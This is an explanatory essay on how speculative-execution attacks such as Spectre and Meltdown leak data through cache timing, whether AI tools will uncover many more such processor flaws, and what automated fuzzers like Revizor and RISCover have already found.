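# Could AI expose processor flaws such as speculation attacks, and would buyers then demand more secure hardware?

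## How a processor can leak data through speculation

A speculation attack reads secrets out of a computer by measuring the traces its processor leaves when it starts work early and then discards that work. Researchers usually call these transient execution attacks, and *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong and Szefer, 2020) uses the two names interchangeably. The public first learned of such attacks in January 2018, with Spectre and Meltdown, and researchers were still disclosing new ones in September 2026. The flaw is in the chip itself, which its maker cannot rewrite after sale the way a software company can rewrite a program. The nature of the flaw partly determines whether AI models will find many more like it, and whether buyers would then ask for different chips.

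### Why processors guess

A processor works in steps called cycles, several billion a second. A read from main memory typically takes over 100 cycles according to Horn (2018) of Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, and several hundred according to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that named one of the two families. Programs often reach forks where the next instruction depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, and a processor that waited at every fork would waste much of its time.

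Instead of waiting to learn which way a fork in the program will go, the processor guesses, using the branch predictor's record of how earlier forks turned out. It saves a checkpoint and continues along the likelier path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, it keeps the results and has saved the waiting time. If the guess was wrong, it discards everything it did since the checkpoint and starts again from there, having lost about as much time as it would have by waiting. Guesses are usually right, so speculation saves a lot of time. Processors also run instructions out of order, starting whichever one has its inputs ready. According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023), designers developed both techniques decades before anyone considered attacks that exploit them, and judged them on speed with little or no thought for security.

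The other remedy for slow memory is the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. A program that reads a memory location gets the same data whether the processor finds it in the cache or fetches it from main memory, but the data arrives sooner from the cache.

That difference in time makes the leak possible. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a processor's architecture, the instructions and results that software can rely on, from its microarchitecture, the way a particular chip produces those results internally. When a guess is wrong, the processor undoes the architectural effects but leaves many of the microarchitectural ones, so data that the discarded work loaded into the cache stays there. Designers saw no harm in this because the processor had restored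 every result a program could read.

### One secret bit

Suppose the secret is a single bit, a 0 or a 1, that the attacker's program has no right to read. Suppose also that there are two ordinary memory locations, Left and Right, which the attacker may read freely, and that neither is in the cache. Say that a read from main memory takes 200 cycles and a read from the cache takes 20. (Both numbers are invented.)

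While running ahead on a wrong guess, the processor reads the secret bit and then fetches Left if the bit is 0 or Right if it is 1. When it discovers the mistake, it discards the bit and whatever it fetched. Under the architecture's rules, these steps have no effect, but the location it fetched is still in the cache. The attacker then reads both locations and times each read. Left takes 200 cycles and Right takes 20, so Right was in the cache and the bit was 1.

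The attacker inferred the bit, without reading it directly, by timing its own reads of two locations it was allowed to read. It ignored what they contained. Eight rounds give one letter of a password, and each round takes very little time. Real measurements are noisier because other programs use the same cache, so an attacker may have to repeat them.

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as the time a read takes. Xiong and Szefer split a speculation attack into two parts, the discarded work and the channel that carries its trace out, and attribute the channel to components that programs share. Attacks can vary in either part. The cache is the usual channel, but Randal lists more than a dozen others that researchers have exploited, including power consumption and clock frequency, so a chip that leaked nothing through its cache might still leak data through another channel.

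### Spectre and Meltdown

The two families of attack that became public in 2018 differ in how the processor comes to read a forbidden secret, which the example did not explain.

A Spectre attack makes the victim's own program read its secret data and leave a trace of it. The attacker influences the branch predictor so that it guesses wrongly while the program is running, and the program briefly executes a path that its programmer had ruled out. No hardware check intervenes, because the program is entitled to read its own data. This typically happens at safety checks. A careful program tests whether a request is within bounds before acting on it, but after the test has succeeded many times, the processor goes ahead before the result is known. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website, warns that error-free programs that follow best practice can leak, and that their safety checks may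 even make them more susceptible. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's program reads the secret directly. The processor is supposed to block ordinary programs from accessing the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. On affected chips, it briefly allowed the read and passed the value to the next instructions before raising an error. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, found this on Intel designs going back to at least 2010, and stress that the attack does not depend on the operating system or on any software flaw. The kernel's memory typically includes a view of all the machine's physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel's memory can read nearly everything held there.

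According to Canella and colleagues, Spectre gets around rules that software sets, while Meltdown gets around rules that the hardware itself should enforce. Meltdown is therefore much easier to remove from a new design. The chip only has to pass on a dummy value instead of the forbidden one, as AMD's processors already did in the original case, although Canella and colleagues found a different Meltdown-type effect on AMD chips. Spectre has no single fix like this because it exploits the guessing itself, which is the feature that customers pay for.

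Horn reported these flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. By 3 January 2018, when the news broke, three teams had independently found Meltdown, and two people had each found Spectre. The underlying ideas had been in print for years. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described leaks through shared resources in 1973. In the mid-2000s Daniel Bernstein and Colin Percival each extracted whole encryption keys by timing caches, and Randal credits Percival with identifying the essential parts of the 2018 attacks more than a decade early. Several people found the flaws at around the same time, which suggests, though it hardly proves, that they had gone unnoticed because no one had put the known pieces together. Canella and colleagues also started from known work. They sorted the known attacks into a tree by cause, looked at the empty branches, and found six attacks that others had overlooked.

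However, the flaws had remained for many years in some of the most closely studied machines in the world, partly because chip makers publish little about the microarchitecture. Horn had to infer much of it by experiment, and warned that his account might not match what the processors really do.

### Other faults in hardware

The attack most similar to a speculation attack is the ordinary cache side channel that Bernstein and Percival used. The attacker watches which memory locations a victim uses in normal running, so no discarded work is involved. Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss (2020) point out in *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* that this yields only information about data, such as whether it came from the cache, whereas speculation attacks expose the data itself. Information about data has been enough to steal keys, but a programmer can guard against this by writing code in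 which a secret never decides which location the program reads next. Speculation undermines that defence because the programmer's precautions cover only the paths that the program is meant to take.

Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips that alters data and does not depend on speculation, so a computer whose processor is free of Spectre could still be vulnerable to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in densely packed rows of cells, and reading one row over and over can disturb its neighbours until some of their bits flip. According to *Retrospective* (2023), the researchers who characterised the effect in 2014 found that more than 80% of the modules they tested, from the three major manufacturers, were vulnerable. Manufacturers added defences, but attackers have found ways around them. *TFL* (2026) recounts that the first attack on DDR5, a recent generation of memory, worked on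 one module in ten, and that a later one produced flips reliably. Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025), in *Thunderhammer*, caused flips in the older DDR4 memory from a device plugged into a Thunderbolt port. *GPUThor* (2026) extends the attack to graphics processors whose memory has error correction.

Logic errors, in which a chip doesn't behave as its manual specifies, are easier to describe. Ormandy's *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* documents one in AMD's Zen 2 processors, which could silently lose changes to certain registers, the small stores that hold values in use. AMD corrected it in August 2022 through microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can partly update after sale. Makers sometimes disable a faulty feature instead. In August 2014, Intel announced a bug in TSX, a feature for coordinating parallel work, and disabled TSX on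 the affected chips, according to OSDev Wiki's *CPU Bugs*.

Processor makers publish lists of such defects, which they call errata. *RemembERR*, a database of the errata that Intel (for its Core line) and AMD published between 2008 and 2022, holds 2,563 entries, or 1,128 after duplicates are removed. Some errata could help an attacker, but many could not. For example, NetBSD's *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c* deals with an AMD erratum that may cause a processor core to hang after about 1,044 days. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors, cites an Intel erratum that may cause the chip to save a pointer incorrectly under rare conditions. A buyer therefore learns very little from a raw count of "processor bugs" found by a tool until someone shows what an attacker could do with them.

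Spectre does not fit this scheme well. Intel (2025) defines errata as design defects or errors that may make a processor deviate from its published specifications. Yet when the attacks were disclosed in 2018, Intel (2018) maintained that a susceptible processor was not necessarily working outside its "intended functional specification". This position has some merit, since the specification defines what results an instruction must give but mostly does not cover what its timing may reveal. Randal accepts that the speculative features work as designed but still counts the outcome as a flaw in the microarchitecture, which seems the better description. Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets would have to specify what a processor may and may not leak. Until they do, a test that only checks a chip's results against its manual will pass a chip that is vulnerable to Spectre.

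### Flaws in firmware and software

Headlines about "chip flaws" are often about mistakes in code rather than in the chip itself. Companies that design processors also write code, including the firmware that starts and controls the hardware and the drivers that let an operating system communicate with it. They report mistakes in this code in security bulletins under their own name, even when the circuits are sound. A rough test is to imagine replacing all the software and firmware on the machine. If the flaw would remain, it is in the silicon. This distinction matters for judging AI, because a model that finds a mistake in a driver has shown that it can read software, but not yet that it can find flaws in circuits.

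Where a flaw is fixed doesn't reliably show whether it is a hardware or software flaw. Linux, Windows and macOS all blocked Meltdown by changing the operating system to hide the kernel's memory more thoroughly from ordinary programs, but the fault was in the processor. On the day of the disclosure, Machek (2018) told fellow Linux developers in a message titled *KAISER, fun with the CPUs* that "these are CPU bugs, not kernel bugs". Some flaws are harder to classify. In 2020 researchers reported a programming mistake in the start-up code of a security controller that Intel builds into its chipsets. The code was in read-only memory, so no update could remove the mistake.

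### What an attacker needs

Nearly all speculation attacks require the attacker to run code on the same machine as the victim, because the trace lies in a component that the two share. The attacks do not require physical access. The need to run code is a real obstacle on a personal computer that runs only programs its owner trusts, and an attacker who has already planted a program there often has easier ways to steal data. Two very common arrangements remove this obstacle.

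One example is the cloud, where a provider divides a server among several customers who pay to run their own code on it. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves as if it were separate. Horn showed that code inside a virtual machine could read the memory of the host system beneath it. The demonstration required a particular version of the host's software and administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which customers normally have.

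The other is the web browser, which downloads small JavaScript programs from almost every page and runs them without asking the user. Browsers confine this code to a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate it from everything else. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read data belonging to the browser process running it. Intel's *Refined Speculative Execution Terminology* classifies attacks like this separately because the attacker and victim are inside the same hardware boundary, and only software checks separate them.

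At least one Spectre attack, cited by Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, was carried out over a network with none of the attacker's code on the target. Intel says attacks are generally hardest when the attacker must find suitable code already in the victim's program instead of supplying it. It is difficult to establish how often anyone has tried these attacks, because they leave no traces in ordinary log files. The discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre said on their website that they didn't know whether criminals or spies had already used either one.

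## Why capable AI might expose more processor flaws

The argument that AI will expose many more flaws like Spectre, and that more secure chips will sell as a result, depends on five premises:

1. Processors already in use contain many exploitable flaws that nobody has found.
2. Discovery is slow mainly because few people have the skill and time to search.
3. AI can do that work.
4. The flaws are useful to attackers and slow to repair.
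5. Buyers would notice and would pay for something better.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If few flaws are left, no amount of labour will turn up many. If the main obstacle is that chip makers keep their designs secret, extra labour will help less than it has in software. And buyers may do nothing even if AI exposes hundreds of flaws. Schneier (2018) pointed out in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors* that throwing away an affected processor didn't help, because nearly every major processor of the previous 20 years was vulnerable in some form and there was nothing else to buy. There is evidence from long before the current AI models on how many flaws remain and what has held back the search for them.

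### How many flaws are left?

Researchers have not found all of these flaws. Canella and colleagues reported six more attacks before the end of 2018. Later ones include microarchitectural data sampling (2019), Retbleed (2022), Downfall (2023) and Branch Privilege Injection (2025), and disclosures continued into September 2026. All of these attacks worked on processors that were already on sale. Retbleed and Branch Privilege Injection also got around defences against Spectre, so some of these discoveries concern incomplete repairs as much as new flaws.

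This record shows that undiscovered flaws had not run out in any of those years, but it is little help in estimating how many there were. Makers kept releasing new designs, and many more researchers took up the subject after 2018, so the steady discoveries could have come from a small number of undiscovered flaws that new designs kept adding to, or from a very large number.

The total number of flaws can be estimated from how often separate searchers find the same ones. Suppose two people separately proofread a manuscript and each finds 20 errors. If 18 of those errors match, the manuscript probably contains about 22 (20 × 20 ÷ 18), but if only one matches, it probably contains about 400. By this reasoning, the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown looks like evidence that few such flaws existed, because several people found the same ones. Intel told a team in Graz, Austria, that it was the fourth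 to report the new class of attack within months, according to a *Wired* article quoted by Gruber (2018). Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers, called this a crazy coincidence.

The estimate only works if the searchers chose where to look independently, and they did not. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018), who came close to finding Meltdown himself, compares processor research to mapping unknown territory. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see the same frontier and tend to explore in the same direction. By the end of 2016, published work had established that a processor did more than it needed to when a program tried to read forbidden memory, and that branch prediction could leak information. Meltdown was by then an unexplored spot surrounded by known territory. If Fogh is right, the overlap shows that researchers were concentrated in one small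 area, and there could be any number of flaws where nobody was looking.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years over whether undiscovered software flaws are sparse or plentiful. Schneier (2014) explained in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* why the answer matters. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes one that an attacker could have used. If they are plentiful, two parties searching the same program will mostly find different flaws, so repairing what one found barely hinders the other. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, which is why people often find the same one at about the same time. For example, two researchers independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, within two days of each other after everyone had missed it for two years.

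Dan Geer, another security specialist, addressed the question in a speech that August and posted the passage to the Dailydave mailing list. He argued that fixing one flaw is a real improvement if there are only six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. Geer leaned towards the view that flaws are scarce. He proposed in the full speech, reproduced by Kill Screen, that the US government buy every flaw on the market at ten times any rival bid and publish it. This plan would be pointless if the supply were endless.

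The data have never settled whether a program's supply of flaws runs out. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that if it did, people would find fewer flaws as the program aged. He found no significant decline in Windows NT 4.0 or three other operating systems. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case the supply is effectively infinite. However, each of the four systems had only between 39 and 111 recorded flaws, so a slow decline could have gone undetected.

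In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) replied with data from OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews, where discoveries of flaws did seem to be declining. In a larger study, he and Stuart Schechter confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower than he had first estimated. Half of the flaws in that study survived for at least 2.6 years.

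*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, which a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The underlying flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of those the group was holding. This low rate could mean that flaws are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one or, as Ablon points out, that flaws are few but hard to find. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) summarises a study that Schneier wrote with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris, which found a higher rate. Of more than 4,300 software flaws, 15% to 20% were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. The private group kept its finds secret and presumably preferred flaws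 that others would miss, which may explain some of the gap.

AI has revived the dispute over whether the supply of software flaws can be exhausted. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that an AI model had found in its Firefox browser, and its article *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026), however, proves that software can contain infinitely many flaws, using a 622-line program that writes a new module with five new flaws every time it runs. The proof is mathematically correct, but the program was built for the purpose, so the result has little bearing on products that people buy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, still lists the question of depletion as open.

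All of this evidence comes from software. Chips differ in one way that favours depletion, which is that their circuits do not change after manufacture. A software update can add flaws to an existing program, but new silicon flaws come only with new designs. Errata Security (2016) suggested a compromise for software, that flaws are sparse in any one heavily studied product, such as the Chrome browser, but the world contains an enormous amount of fast-changing code. This seems to suit chips too. The main processors from Intel and AMD would be the equivalent of Chrome. Graphics processors, AI accelerators and the many smaller chips in phones and cars have had far less attention, and more of their flaws may remain undiscovered.

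### Official counts of hardware flaws

Public records seem to be a more direct measure. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards institute NIST, sorts published flaws into categories of weakness, some specific to hardware. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* counts 1 record in the hardware categories in 2010, 2 in 2015, 115 in 2020, 265 in 2022 and 566 in 2025. The company says hardware records have grown about four times as fast as software records.

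These figures are hard to reconcile with NIST's own. In February 2024, Mell and Bojanova (2024) wrote in *Your Hardware has Bugs* that they knew of only 131 published hardware vulnerabilities, half the number Arteris counts for 2022 alone. Both work at NIST, and Mell created the database. They may have defined "hardware" more narrowly, or the database's maintainers may have since added categories to old entries. Whatever the reason, the exact numbers deserve little weight.

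Other counts also differ. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the categories, used a language model and then human reviewers to look for records from 2021 to 2024 whose root cause lay in hardware, and found 1,026 (*2025 CWE MIHW Methodology*, 2025). When MITRE combined its sources and examined 4,112 entries more closely, it discarded 3,034 because they concerned software, firmware or communication protocols. After it removed duplicates and unclear cases, only 478 entries had enough detail to identify the hardware weakness. Lin, Ghimire and colleagues (*LLM-HyPZ*, 2025) ran a similar search over 114,836 records from the same years and classed 1,742 as hardware-related, many of them flaws in firmware or flaws that require physical access to the device.

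Changes in how flaws are recorded and reported also explain at least part of the steep rise. MITRE introduced its hardware categories only in 2020, so a flaw recorded in 2010 or 2015 usually had no hardware category. After Spectre, chip makers set up larger security teams and began to report more flaws. Mell and Bojanova add that makers do not always disclose flaws, partly because they cannot patch them, so the records also depend on what each company chooses to publish.

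Even an accurate count would include only reported flaws. An increase from 115 to 566 could mean that people are uncovering a large number of hidden flaws, or that they now label and publish flaws they used to keep quiet about. None of these counts separates speculation attacks from other flaws. The records support the claim that people report more hardware flaws than they did ten years ago, but estimating how many remain hidden requires other evidence.

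### What AI would change if the stock is small, medium or huge

A simple model shows why the number of hidden flaws matters. Like the reliability models Rescorla used, it assumes that the number of flaws people find in a year is proportional to the number still hidden. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose that shipped processors contain 300 unknown flaws. Researchers find 5% of them each year, which is 15, and new designs add another 15, so the stock stays at 300 and the rate of discovery never changes. Now suppose that AI raises the share to 25%. In the first year researchers find 75 flaws. That leaves 225, new designs bring the stock up to 240, and in the second year they find 60. In the third year they find 49. In year *n* the number is

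15 + 60 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹

which falls back towards 15. By then only 60 flaws are hidden at any time, because a quarter of 60 is 15. The surge has brought 240 extra flaws to light, and afterwards researchers find exactly as many each year as they did before AI arrived. The lasting difference is that a new flaw now stays hidden for about four years on average instead of twenty.

A starting rate of 15 discoveries a year could also fit very different numbers of hidden flaws. There might be only 30, of which researchers find half each year, or 300,000, of which they find one in 20,000. The table shows what would happen in each case if AI made the search five times as productive, with discoveries capped at the number of flaws that exist.

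| Hidden flaws at the start | Found per year before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 300 | 15 | 75 | 60 | 49 | 34 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 15 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With 30 flaws, discoveries surge for a year and then return to normal. With 300,000, they stay at 75 a year indefinitely, and after ten years researchers have found about 750, or a quarter of one percent. Repairing all of those would make an attacker's search barely harder. A temporary surge may justify a round of repairs, whereas a permanent fivefold increase would be a reason to change how processors speculate.

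All three rows look identical before the surge begins, so we cannot tell from the discovery rate so far which one applies. The second and third years would be much more informative than the first.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) presents a more elaborate version of this model for a large organisation's computer systems. As in the simpler model, AI finds the accumulated flaws in a temporary burst, then the discovery rate settles at a floor set by how fast new flaws arrive. Faghani also limits how quickly defenders can make repairs, so a burst that exceeds their capacity creates a backlog. Such a backlog would be serious for chips, which are slower to repair than software.

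The model simplifies a good deal. It treats every flaw as equally easy to find, but if AI finds the easy ones first, discoveries will fall faster than the table shows. If AI can find flaws that people could never have found, the effective stock is larger than experience suggests. Mozilla saw no sign of this in Firefox, where a top human researcher could have found everything the AI did. Designers can use AI too, and every flaw they catch before manufacture lowers the figure of 15 new flaws a year.

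The evidence indicates that shipped processors still contain unknown flaws, some of which have probably been there for many years, as Meltdown had. It is plausible that hundreds of them are exploitable, but nobody has shown this.

### Who looks for these flaws

The history of Spectre and Meltdown supports the second premise, that skilled labour is scarce. According to Fortune (2018), Jann Horn began reading Intel's processor manuals, which run to thousands of pages, in late April 2017, and wasn't looking for a major flaw. He reported the attacks on 1 June. Daniel Gruss of the Graz team was amazed that Horn had done it alone, because Gruss's own group had clues about where to start. Horn found the flaws in little more than a month, though they had been in most of the world's computers for over a decade, which suggests that very few people had seriously tried.

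Fogh writes that he worked for a security company whose customers paid for other things, so he did most of his processor research in the evenings. In March 2017 he took his idea to colleagues in Graz, but they had no time either, and the project stopped until July. An injury to his climbing partner then freed some evenings for the work, he writes. He spent much of his time on experiments that were too complicated, simplified them too far, and published a negative result shortly before leaving on holiday.

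Fogh was short of time, but he and the Graz researchers also doubted that the attack could work. A research group with three people and little spare time tends to skip ideas that will probably fail. Extra help makes such ideas easier to try, even if it doesn't directly remove the doubt.

### The case for acceleration

Arteris makes the fullest case that AI will relieve this shortage, but it has a clear commercial interest in readers expecting a wave of hardware flaws. It sells technology to chip designers, including Radix, which checks a design for security flaws before manufacture, and its article recommends Radix as part of the remedy.

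A human expert can read only a fraction of the relevant papers, patents and lists of known defects, whereas a language model can take in nearly all of them. This could matter a lot, because Meltdown and the six attacks that Canella and colleagues added all came from combining published work. Such a model should be good at making discoveries of this kind, but that isn't evidence that it could open up a wholly new area.

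Arteris also expects AI to take over the tedious work of studying the documentation, writing small test programs, running them, interpreting the measurements and starting again with a slight change. It thinks AI could try thousands or even millions of variations and do months of work in hours. Researchers were automating parts of this long before language models. Fogh became so frustrated with searching the processor's internals by hand that in 2016 he wrote a program, Covert Shotgun, to try combinations for him, and later automated tools have found many real flaws. Language models might add the judgement needed between runs, such as deciding what a strange measurement means and what to test next.

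### Where chips resist

Axel Poschmann, a vice president at PQShield, is more sceptical. In TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* (August 2026), he argues that language models do well on software because they can connect facts scattered across a huge body of code. Side-channel researchers, by contrast, carefully measure timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions and use statistics to extract a faint signal, and they already have good methods for doing so. He therefore expects the benefit of AI in this work to be "more incremental than transformational".

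Poschmann also has a commercial interest, but it favors the opposite conclusion. PQShield sells cryptographic designs for chips and software that include protection against side channels, so it benefits if customers believe this work still needs specialists.

His objection is strongest for the cases he has in mind, mostly attacks on cryptographic hardware. It applies less well to speculation attacks, where measurement is often simple because a short program can detect whether a read came from the cache. It is harder to work out which sequence of instructions will make a particular processor speculatively use data it should not access. That involves reading manuals and papers, guessing at undocumented behaviour, and testing the guess, which is closer to what Poschmann says language models are good at.

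Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An AI model searching Firefox for flaws can read the source code, but an outsider studying an Intel or AMD processor cannot read its RTL, the source code that describes its circuits, and has to infer the design from the outside, as Horn did. Researchers are now trying to automate this inference. *ProcReverser* (2026) applies several cooperating AI agents to working out a processor's undocumented internals. If such systems work reliably, secrecy will slow the search for flaws but not stop it.

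There is also little public RTL for models to learn from. Arteris contrasts 395 million public repositories on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, with fewer than 900 archived designs at OpenCores, a collection of open hardware, and a few dozen production-quality open processor designs. It estimates the overall difference at about four orders of magnitude. It is less clear how much this matters for finding speculation attacks. Horn and the Graz team had no RTL either, and the papers that pointed towards Meltdown were public. The shortage probably matters most when a model has to judge a design directly, for instance when a chip maker asks it to review new circuits.

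The last obstacle is that a test for a silicon flaw has to run on the actual chip, often on several generations of it, and enough times to separate a leak from noise. A program, by contrast, can be copied to a thousand rented machines and tested on all of them. The need for physical testing limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on reading, programming and interpretation and two on running tests. (These numbers are invented too.) If AI cuts the eight weeks to one, the project takes three weeks, which is about three times as fast. Even if AI did the eight weeks' work instantly, the tests would still take two weeks, so the project could go at most five times as fast, which is the increase that the model above assumed. A team can get past this limit by buying more machines. This is affordable for common chips, which cost little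 compared with researchers, but harder for chips that are rare, expensive or owned by only a few cloud companies.

Chip makers face much lower barriers. They have the RTL, simulators that show every internal signal, and the chips. Some also have access to strong models that the public cannot use. According to Arteris, Anthropic gave Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom access to its restricted Mythos model, and OpenAI named Intel as a partner in its own restricted security programme. If AI speeds up discovery, it may do so first inside these companies, and a maker that finds a flaw in a chip it cannot patch has reasons to keep quiet. The number of flaws that AI finds could then rise well before the number that buyers hear about.

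## What automated search tools have already found in processors

Automated tools were finding flaws in finished chips years before anyone tried using language models to do it. Since 2020, programs that generate tests, run them on a processor and look for odd behaviour have exposed leaks in chips from Intel, AMD and several smaller makers. One leak let a virtual machine read the memory of another on the same server. These results help assess the third premise, that AI can do the searching, because they show how much of the work did not need AI and which parts people still do.

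Fuzzing ordinary software means feeding a program millions of strange inputs and waiting for it to crash. Processors are harder to fuzz because there are far too many possible inputs and because a chip that is leaking secrets usually doesn't crash.

### Too many programs to try

The input to a processor is a program, so a fuzzer for processors has to write programs. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, counted 12,598 instructions that one Intel chip would accept. At 1,000 tests a second, a tool could try every pair of those instructions in less than two days, but every sequence of three would take 63 years and every sequence of four about 800,000 years. These times don't account for the data the instructions work on, which often decides whether a flaw appears.

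Every tool therefore searches a tiny part of the space, and its designers choose which part. Some tools start from known attacks and vary them. Others keep the sequences very short, favour instructions that programs rarely use, or adjust the search according to the results of earlier tests.

### Recognising a leak when nothing crashes

A speculation attack produces no error for a search tool to catch. The tool can measure which data a test program left in the cache, but all programs leave something there, so it needs a way to distinguish an ordinary trace from one that reveals a secret.

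A leakage contract specifies what a processor may reveal. Kocher and colleagues wanted instruction sets to include this kind of specification, but here testers write it themselves. For instance, a program might use the secret bit from the earlier example to choose between reading Left and Right, but only on a path it is never meant to take. The tester runs the program twice, with the bit set to 0 and then to 1, and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the contract allows the processor to reveal only which memory locations a program reads in normal running. Both runs normally read the same locations, so they should look identical from outside. If the cache holds Left after one run and Right after the other, the secret has affected something an attacker can measure, and the chip has broken the contract.

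Write C(p, x) for what the contract allows program p to reveal on input x, and H(p, x) for what the tester measures on the hardware. The tool looks for a program and two inputs, a and b, where

C(p, a) = C(p, b) but H(p, a) ≠ H(p, b).

The contract only has to predict whether two runs should look alike, not what the cache will contain, so a fairly simple simulator can serve as the reference for a very complicated chip whose design is secret.

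Testers can also use the contract to filter out leaks they already know about. If they rewrite it to allow for wrong guesses at forks, the program above no longer violates it, and the tool reports only leaks that this kind of guessing doesn't explain. But a contract that allows more may also hide a new leak that resembles a known one.

Differential testing needs no contract. The tester compares two things that should behave identically, such as two chips that implement the same instruction set, and investigates any difference. Comparing only the results will miss Spectre, but it can catch flaws that make a chip give a wrong answer, and some of those flaws are worse than Spectre.

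### From Medusa to GhostWrite

The early tools looked for variations on attacks that people had already found. Transynther, the program that produced Medusa (2020), randomly altered known Meltdown attacks and tested the results. It found a new leak in Intel processors, through a buffer that combines writes to memory. Tol and colleagues think it succeeded because small changes to a known attack were enough to reach the leak, and they doubt that the approach extends much further.

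*Osiris*, a 2021 paper by Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, presented a tool that searches for side channels. The tool took a processor's instructions from a machine-readable list and tested them in groups of three. The first instruction put a component into a known state, the second might disturb that state, and the third was timed to see whether it had. The tool found four timing channels that nobody had described before.

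Revizor, which Microsoft and academic partners introduced in 2022, applied leakage contracts to commercial chips. According to Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor*, it rediscovered Spectre and several later attacks and found some unknown variants, but it was too slow to find a new class of leak. In *Hide and Seek with Spectres*, Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023) made the testing up to a hundred times as fast. This allowed longer tests on Intel and AMD chips, which exposed two new types of leak that both people and tools had missed, one in string comparison and one in division. In this case, the researchers made progress by speeding up the search and needed no new insight into the chips.

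Fuzzing also uncovered Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that became public in 2023. Tavis Ormandy of Google ran random programs both normally and with barriers that stopped the chip from running ahead, then compared the results. They should always match, but on Zen 2 they sometimes didn't. LRQA, a security consultancy, traces the fault to how the chip undoes a wrong guess just after an optimisation involving its vector registers, which hold several values at once. A program could read data that other programs had left in those registers. Zenbleed involves speculation, but the secret appears in an ordinary result, so the attacker doesn't have to time anything.

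Researchers found GhostWrite (2024) by comparing different chips. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may implement, but most of the faster chips that use it have secret designs. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues ran the same short random programs on eight RISC-V processors from three makers and treated any result that differed from the majority as suspicious. They favoured instructions that are rare in real software, which the makers had presumably tested least. Their tool ran up to 59,205 instructions a second on a single core and found many bugs within seconds.

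The comparison exposed four new vulnerabilities. Three let any program freeze the machine. The fourth, GhostWrite, affected two processors from the Chinese maker T-Head and let an ordinary program write to any location in physical memory. The researchers used GhostWrite to take complete control of a machine and showed that it worked on rented cloud servers.

RISCover also suggests that outsiders don't always need a chip's RTL to find its flaws. T-Head has published this source code for two of the tested processors, including one of those with GhostWrite. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a leading tool for testing RTL could not have found the flaws in those two, because the flaws were either missing from the published source, which differed from the chip T-Head sold, or outside the range of programs that the tool generates. RISCover also rediscovered 22 of the 23 bugs that the RTL tool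 had found in other designs. However, it needs several chips to compare and treats the majority result as correct, so it would accept a flaw that most of them shared. It also excludes instructions that only one chip supports.

### Testing the boundaries between customers

*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough published search of this kind, which used a new version of Revizor. The original Revizor ran each test inside the kernel, so it could show that a chip leaked but not that the leak crossed from one customer or program to another. The new version builds tests in which several parties take turns on the processor, for example a victim's virtual machine, the host system and an attacker's virtual machine. The researchers write a template that fixes the order of the turns, and the tool fills each turn with random instructions. Under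 the strictest contract, the attacker must learn nothing about the victim.

The researchers tested four boundaries: from a host to a virtual machine, between virtual machines, from the kernel to an ordinary program, and between programs. They used three Intel and three AMD processors, some designed before Meltdown became public and some after. In 304 campaigns, the tool ran almost 30 million random programs and took more than 20 billion measurements. This took 88 machine-days, or about two weeks if all six machines ran at once.

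The tool found four new leaks:

- On AMD's Zen 4, a virtual machine could work out data from another virtual machine's memory, one bit at a time, if the victim had recently used that data.
- Also on Zen 4, an ordinary program could recover values that the kernel had recently written to memory.
- On all three Intel chips and one AMD chip, a program could read a register that usually holds an identification number for the processor core. Intel had already documented this on its own chips, so only the AMD case was new.
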